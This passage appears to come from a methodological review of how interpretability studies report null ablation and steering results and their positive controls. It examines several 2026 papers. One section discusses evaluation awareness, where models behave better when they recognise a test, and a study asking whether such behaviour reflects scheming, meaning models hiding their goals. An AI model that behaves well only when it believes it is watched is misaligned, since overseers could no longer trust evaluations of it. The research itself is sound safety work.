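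Damaged text can look like success or failure depending on how the researcher scores it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) therefore reports the share of degenerate and off-topic responses next to the steering result at every dose. Before the main experiment, the experimenters also searched for a layer where some dose could change the outcome for every prompt. Finding such a layer is a useful positive control for steering because it shows that an edit there can change the behaviour, though it doesn't show that every direction should be able to do so.

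A rank correlation can miss a real effect if the curve rises and then falls. Suppose five increasing doses have effects of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The middle dose worked well, but the correlation is −0.3, which looks like a weak effect in the wrong direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found curves of roughly this shape when steering an agent's autonomy and its deference to users, with a sudden collapse at high doses. For the agent's eagerness to use tools, middle doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For two other traits, higher doses suppressed the agent's usual behaviour without replacing it.

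The deference direction collapsed at a multiplier of 3, where the autonomy direction still worked, perhaps partly because the deference vector was 2.7 times as long. But across all five traits, vector length did not predict the shape of the curve, and the paper concludes that the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. A steering strength that is safe and effective for one direction may therefore be useless for another in the same model, so researchers need a separate curve for each direction they report as having no effect.

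## How published studies report null interventions and their controls

Published null results vary widely in their controls. The table below covers seven null results from six papers. For each, it shows which intervention had no effect, whether the researchers also ran one that did, whether the two shared a site, code and metric, and how large the effect of the successful intervention was. The papers are not a representative sample, and four of them have a single author.

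Three of the six studies appeared earlier in this report. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* ablated parts of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* removed a direction associated with abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. *Representation Without Control* tried to steer a model's wagers.

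In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) connected a block of layers from Google's language model Gemma 4 31B to a simulated robot and ablated attention heads in that block. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered Pythia models saved at eight stages of training. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested whether one learned feature could make a 27-billion-parameter model better at judging when to decline a question.

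| Study | Intervention with a null result | Intervention that had an effect | Same site, code and metric? | Size of that effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* | Zeroing the top five "regulatory" heads | Zeroing 20 random heads | Same code and metric, other heads | 0.007 |
| The same paper | Zeroing MLP outputs in layer 15, and in layers 13 to 15 | Zeroing them in layer 8 | Same code and metric, other layer | 0.005 |
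| Bektursun | Four named heads did no more damage than control heads | Zeroing the control heads | Same layers, code and metric | 20 to 25 points |
| *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* | Ablating the direction in Llama-3.1-8B | Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-7B | Same code and metric, other model | 4.8 points |
| *Representation Without Control* | Steering wagers | Steering a yes-or-no judgement | Same layer, but another direction and metric | 5.8 points |
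| Xun | Steering in 43 of 48 settings | Steering in the other five settings | Same code and metric, other models or training stages | At most 0.016 logits |
| Vicentino | Steering with one feature | Ablating 200 features together | No, another operation and more features | 4 to 8 standard deviations from random sets |

Only one of these papers calls its effective intervention in the table a positive control. The others used theirs as a random comparison or a main result. These interventions can still show that the code and metric work, but usually at a different site or in a different model from the null intervention.

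### An exact zero in the single-cell study

Geneformer has 18 layers with 18 attention heads each. The experimenter used the attention between two genes to predict whether one affects the other, and checked the predictions against laboratory data on 280 genes that other researchers had silenced one at a time. The metric is the AUROC, the probability that a gene whose activity changed gets a higher score than one whose activity did not. Random scores would give 0.5, and the intact model scored 0.704.

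The experimenter then ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. Zeroing the top five heads left the score at 0.704. Zeroing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, a drop that was not statistically significant. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was a statistically significant drop. The paper concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

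Zeroing the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, as did zeroing layer 15's output alone. Zeroing layer 8's MLP output changed the score by 0.005, but this does not show that an edit in layer 13 or later could change it.

Removing the MLPs probably could not have changed the score. The paper reports a score of 0.704 for attention in layer 13 and about 0.74 for layer 15. The ablation runs also start from 0.704, so they very probably take their score from layer 13. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so the model computes layer 13's attention before it reaches any of the ablated MLPs. The 18 heads of layer 14, which the experimenter also zeroed without effect, come after layer 13's attention too.

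This is an inference from the matching scores, and the layer numbers add some doubt. They run from 0 to 17 in one table and reach 18 elsewhere, so the sites could be off by one. But the paper's list of statistical tests also supports it. Five interventions have an average change of 0.0000 and no p-value: the two MLP ablations, the ablation of layer 14's heads, and two ablations of heads chosen by a ranking that favours late layers. Rounding alone doesn't explain the missing p-values, because the top ten regulatory heads also have an average change of 0.0000 but have a p-value of 0.94. The test compares pairs of results and can't produce a p-value if every pair is identical, so probably none of the 280 scores changed.

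To check whether the interventions had altered the model, the experimenter measured how far the activations and logits turned from the direction they had without intervention, with zero meaning no change.

| MLP outputs removed | Largest change in activations | Change in logits | Average change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Layer 15 | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.0000 |
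| Layers 13 to 15 | 0.190 | 0.012 | 0.0000 |

The paper takes these changes as proof that the null results do not come from ineffective interventions. The changes do show that the hooks ran and that the edits reached the model's output. But the score comes from attention inside the model, and an edit can change the final logits without passing through layer 13's attention. Only the layer 8 edit, the smallest disturbance in the table, changed the score, which makes sense if the other sites are too late to affect it.

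The surprising result about random heads may have the same cause. Attention matches the database best in layer 15, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score. A random set of 20 would include about 13 or 14 heads from earlier layers. The random result is also unstable. Zeroing 50 random heads changed the score by 0.0002, less than a thirtieth of the effect of zeroing 20.

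The direction of the layer 8 effect is unclear. The paper's text describes it as a drop, but the list of tests gives it a negative sign, which marks a rise elsewhere in the list. A rise would still show that the score can change.

The experimenter could settle most of this by reading the score from a later layer, or by ablating the layers just before the 13th. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a decisive positive control showing that its methods can recover known regulatory structure. It notes that simple statistics about each gene reach scores of 0.88 to 0.94, so the task is not too hard. Those scores support the paper's main conclusion that attention adds nothing useful to the gene statistics. That conclusion rests on separate analyses without ablation, and the scores do not help interpret the ablation results.

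### A predicted null in Gemma

Bektursun kept layers 24 to 29 of Gemma fixed and trained small input and output layers around them, so that a model trained on text could process strings of bits or a robot's movements. Four of the 192 heads stood out in two tests. They attended strongly to repeated words in English sentences, and ablating them reduced performance on bit-string tasks unusually sharply.

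For a simulated walking robot, Bektursun predicted that these four heads would not stand out, because the relevant layer for that task was thought to be layer 24 and the ablation covered only layers 25 to 29. Zeroing one of the four heads lowered the robot's score by 6 to 25 points, compared with 20 to 25 points for control heads. Bektursun considers the prediction confirmed.

Ablating a single head from either group lowered the score, so the null result concerns the difference between the groups. The control heads therefore largely serve as a positive control, showing that the experiment could detect the effect of ablating one head in the same range of layers. They are better suited to this than a whole layer would be, because their effect is the size of one head's. The experiment detected no special role for the four named heads, but heads in these layers clearly matter for walking.

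The explanation for the null result is less convincing. Bektursun identified layer 24 by leaving out layers one at a time, and the robot scored 1.66 points higher without it. The ablated model did not contain layer 24, so whatever made the robot walk must have been in layers 25 to 29 or in the trained input and output layers. The absence of layer 24 therefore does not explain why the named heads were unremarkable.

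The same paper reports a null result with a much more complete control. In the associative recall task, the model has to return the item that followed a given cue. Bektursun zeroed different sets of heads in all six layers and measured the share of wrong bits, which would be 0.50 if the model were guessing.

| Heads zeroed | Error on associative recall | Error on three other bit-string tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
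| None | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| The four named heads | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| The other 188 heads | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| All 192 heads | 0.49 | 0.50 |

On associative recall, removing the four heads raised the error by 0.02, about 5% of the 0.44 increase from removing all the heads. Both ablations used the same layers, prompts and metric, and removing these four heads did a lot of damage on the other three tasks, so a broken hook can't explain the small effect. The experiment lacks a run that removes only four random heads.

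The small effect also depends on the training run. In an earlier test, zeroing one of the four heads raised the error on associative recall by 0.097, nearly five times the later effect of zeroing all four. Bektursun attributes the difference to retraining the interface, since the model can rely on different heads for the same job each time. A null result from one trained copy may therefore not hold in another.

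A further experiment shows how much the choice of control head matters. In a task where the robot arranges cubes, zeroing one of the named heads lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Zeroing a control head from the same layer lowered it to 46.7%, so the drop from the named head was 3.2 times as large. But the control head was one of the less important ones. Zeroing a head in that layer lowered the success rate by 25.9 points on average, about half the drop from the named head. Compared with a head whose output weights were similar in size, the named head caused a drop only 1.2 times as large. If the researcher had used that head as the only control, the experiment might have looked like a null.

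### A negative control with a wide interval

The capitulation study used trivia questions that the model first answered correctly. The user then objected, and the experimenters measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. They looked for a direction that separated cases where the model switched from cases where it kept its answer, and considered the direction usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70. They then ablated the direction in three models.

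| Model | AUROC of the direction | Normal rate of switching | Change after ablation (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* uses Qwen2.5-1.5B as the negative control because that model's direction had failed the test. It treats the result as no effect and concludes that the ablation does not simply disturb any model it is applied to. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is too wide to support this conclusion. It includes −4.8, the full effect found in Qwen2.5-7B, and the two estimates differ by only about one standard error. Ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would be a more direct check.

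The Llama result is a better null because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points, as the paper notes. But the experimenters report no ablation in Llama that changed the rate of switching, so the evidence that their code can change it comes from a different model. The study's labelled positive control doesn't supply this evidence for Llama, because it didn't involve ablation. It tested whether the same fitting method could find a direction separating conversations with an objection from those without one, and the method did so perfectly in all eight models. The experimenters could have ablated the objection direction they had already found in Llama. A change in the rate of switching would have given them a positive control with the same model, code and metric as the null. If the rate hadn't changed, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model need not use every direction that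 a probe can read.

In the software needed for the ablation, about 13% of Llama's responses also fell into repetitive loops, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the software used for the ordinary runs. Because the loops were equally common in both conditions, they probably didn't create a difference between them. But they could have hidden part of one, since a response stuck in a loop has little chance to show the ablation's effect.

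The experimenters used 32-bit arithmetic throughout, after finding that 16-bit formats changed 10% to 12% of the labels in a test. A no-op control would not reveal this noise if both runs used the same format.

The paper also argues that a direction has a causal effect only if its AUROC is well above the 0.70 threshold. The evidence for this comes from the three models in the table. The experimenters' plan also required them to ablate a direction in a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the AUROC was 0.720, but they postponed that run to save money and predict that it will show no effect.

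### Steering with weak or missing positive controls

In *Representation Without Control*, the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. If the steering direction controlled the wagers, positive and negative strengths should have moved them in opposite directions. Steering at +50 raised the average wager by 7 francs, but steering at −50 also raised it, by 12 francs. At +150 the increase was 13 francs. The median change was zero each time.

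In the positive control, the model judged whether an outcome was settled or still open. The share of "settled" answers rose from 14.0% to 19.8% at a steering strength of +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. With 648 prompts, the rise is almost three standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent, and the fall is about one. So the steering probably had an effect, but a weak one, even on the judgement it should have influenced most directly. This makes the null result harder to interpret, because the wagers may not depend on this direction, or the steering may have been too weak to change them.

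The comparison also excludes about a quarter of the prompts, because the model's answer could not be read as two numbers in at least one of the two runs. If steering disrupted the format of the answers it affected most, the averages omit those answers.

Xun's study is much larger, covering six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage onwards. Xun added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the margin between the right answer's logit and its closest rival's. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the change was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length at the same site. In the other five, all within the first 8,000 training steps, steering lowered the margin four times and raised it once.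 About two of 48 would fall outside that range by chance.

Random directions are a good negative control, but they don't show that steering of this strength could have changed the margin much. The five exceptions don't show it either, since a push of length 1 never had an effect above 0.016 logits, which would change the odds between two answers by less than 2%. Random directions had about as little effect, with a median of 0.033 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model. A push of this length seems to hardly affect the output in any direction. Zolfaghari measured an average activation norm of 108 in Pythia-1.4B, so a push of length 1 would be about 1% of a typical activation there.

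Xun argues that intervention strength doesn't explain the null result, because the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. The main text doesn't give those strengths or report one at which the output clearly changed, so they may all have been too low.

Because the push had a fixed length, its size relative to the activation also changed during training. In the largest model, the activation's typical extent along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times that extent to less than half of it. The paper's finding that steering lags behind readability is based on comparing pushes of these very different relative sizes.

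A useful positive control here would be to steer along the gradient of the answer margin, at the same site and with a vector of the same length. If that moved the margin by half a logit while the probe's direction moved it by a hundredth of a logit, the null result would be evidence about the probe's direction. Xun mentions checks of every measuring instrument, but the main text does not describe one in which steering had to change the answer.

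Vicentino began with a feature that separated names known to the model from unknown ones fairly well (AUROC 0.814). Steering with this feature alone had no effect on whether the model refused at the right times. Ablating 200 features together had an effect four to eight standard deviations away from that of ablating random sets of 200. The ablation can't serve as a positive control for the steering because it differed in both the operation and the number of features.

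A positive control needs an effect of the expected kind as well as a large one. Vicentino's intervention would have passed the comparison with random features, even though it made the model invent more when the aim was to make it judge better. When Vicentino had another language model check the answers, the share of wrong answers about known names had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

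### When the behaviour might depend on being tested

Language models can sometimes recognise that a prompt comes from a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model refuses harmful requests mainly because it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers therefore try to suppress the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. When it doesn't, they may conclude that awareness does not drive the behaviour, but that conclusion requires evidence that the intervention reduced awareness and that the behaviour could have changed.

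The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is talking to a real user. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models given this instruction still classified 15% to 55% of conversations as evaluations, depending on the model and the writing style. Writing in the style of an AI researcher raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. A study that finds no difference between "test" and "real use" instructions may therefore have compared two conditions in which the model often classified conversations as tests.

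Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for MLP neurons whose activations differed between sentences in which a model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning, while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses without the intervention and in at most 1.4% with it. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

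The check on what the models wrote is strong evidence that the intervention did something, but a model might stop mentioning the test and still represent it internally. Feng and colleagues also used a probe that could distinguish testing from deployment with an AUROC of 0.814. Fixing the 30,000 chosen neurons lowered the probe's score, measured before the model began reasoning, by 1.98. Fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop may be a general effect of fixing so many neurons. The random neurons matched the chosen ones in number and layer, but not in how much the intervention changed the activations.

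In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. This does not show that the model had refused because it knew about the test, since refusals also fell in responses that never mentioned one. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing mentions account for only 4% to 10% of the drop. Because the chosen neurons also write along directions associated with refusal, they repeated the intervention after projecting the refusal direction out of its change to each MLP's output. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of testing stayed rare, so part of the original effect came from altering refusal directly. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier steering studies, including one by Anthropic, in which suppressing awareness also changed safety-related behaviour.

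An overlap of this kind could also produce a misleading null. Suppose that suppressing awareness lowers a model's refusal rate by 5 percentage points, but the same edit also pushes its activations towards refusal, which raises the rate by 5 points. The refusal rate stays the same, and the researcher concludes that awareness has no influence on it. Counting mentions would not reveal the problem, because the number would still fall. She would have to measure how far the edit moves activations along the refusal direction, or repeat the edit with that movement removed.

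Baek and colleagues report a null result about why models sometimes appear better behaved when they believe that someone is monitoring them. The models might be scheming, which means hiding their own goals, or they might be trying to please the researchers. The study chose features associated with each explanation in the open model GPT-OSS-20B and used them for probing and steering. It concluded that current methods cannot distinguish the two mechanistically, which rightly limits the claim to the methods. To claim that the mechanisms are the same, the researchers would first need to show that the methods can separate two motives known to differ, for example in models trained to have one or the other.

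### A template for reporting a null result

None of these studies reports every control a reader would want, but most of those controls appear in some published study. The table lists what a report of a null ablation should contain and gives a published example, or a close one, of each item.

| Item | What to report | Published example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and replacement | The component, the point where the code edits it, the tokens covered, and the value that replaces it | Feng and colleagues fixed MLP neurons at average values during both reading and writing |
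| No-op result | The largest change in any logit after writing back the original activations | Khan and colleagues measured a difference of 0.0 |
| Whole-layer effect | The effect of the same call on every component of that kind, with an interval and the pass threshold | Bektursun zeroed all 192 heads and raised the error from 0.05 to 0.49, but gave no interval |
| Target effect | The effect in its original units, with an interval | The ablation in Llama-3.1-8B changed switching by +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
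| Random and size-matched controls | The spread over several random sets, and the effect of a scrambled change of the same size | Kousar and Zia averaged ten shuffles for each block |
| Smallest detectable effect | The effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time | *Outcome Monitors* gives 17 to 19 points |
| Claim | The component, prompts, metric and margin to which the conclusion applies | Baek and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods |

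If the metric doesn't come from the network's final output, the report should also state where it comes from. That sentence would have resolved most of the doubt about the single-cell study. For steering, the researcher should report the effect of a direction known to change the metric, applied at the same site and strength, instead of the whole-layer effect. The researcher should also report the largest strength tested.

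All of this fits into a paragraph. The experiment and every number in the following sample are invented.

> We ablated head 3 of layer 5 at every token by replacing its output, before the output projection, with its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Our metric was the log-probability of the correct answer at the model's final output, averaged over 2,000 prompts. Writing back the original activations changed no logit by more than 0.00001. Ablating all 12 heads of layer 5 with the same call lowered the metric by 1.84 nats (95% interval 1.75 to 1.93), above our pass threshold of 0.5. Ablating head 3 lowered it by 0.006 nats (90% interval −0.002 to 0.014). Ablating the other 11 heads one at a time lowered it by 0.031 nats on average, ranging from −0.004 to 0.120. Adding a shuffled version of head 3's change lowered it by 0.004 nats (90% interval −0.004 to 0.012). We had an 80% chance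 of detecting a drop of 0.014 nats. Before the experiment, we chose 0.02 nats as the largest negligible effect. On these prompts, and with the rest of the model intact, replacing head 3's output with its average therefore had a negligible effect on the correct answer's log-probability. We did not test whether other components compensated.

The 90% interval for head 3 implies a standard error of about 0.005 nats, and multiplying the unrounded error by 2.8 gives the detectable drop of 0.014 nats. A drop of 0.02 nats would lower the correct answer's probability by about 2% of its value, so readers can tell that the experiment does not settle questions about smaller changes.
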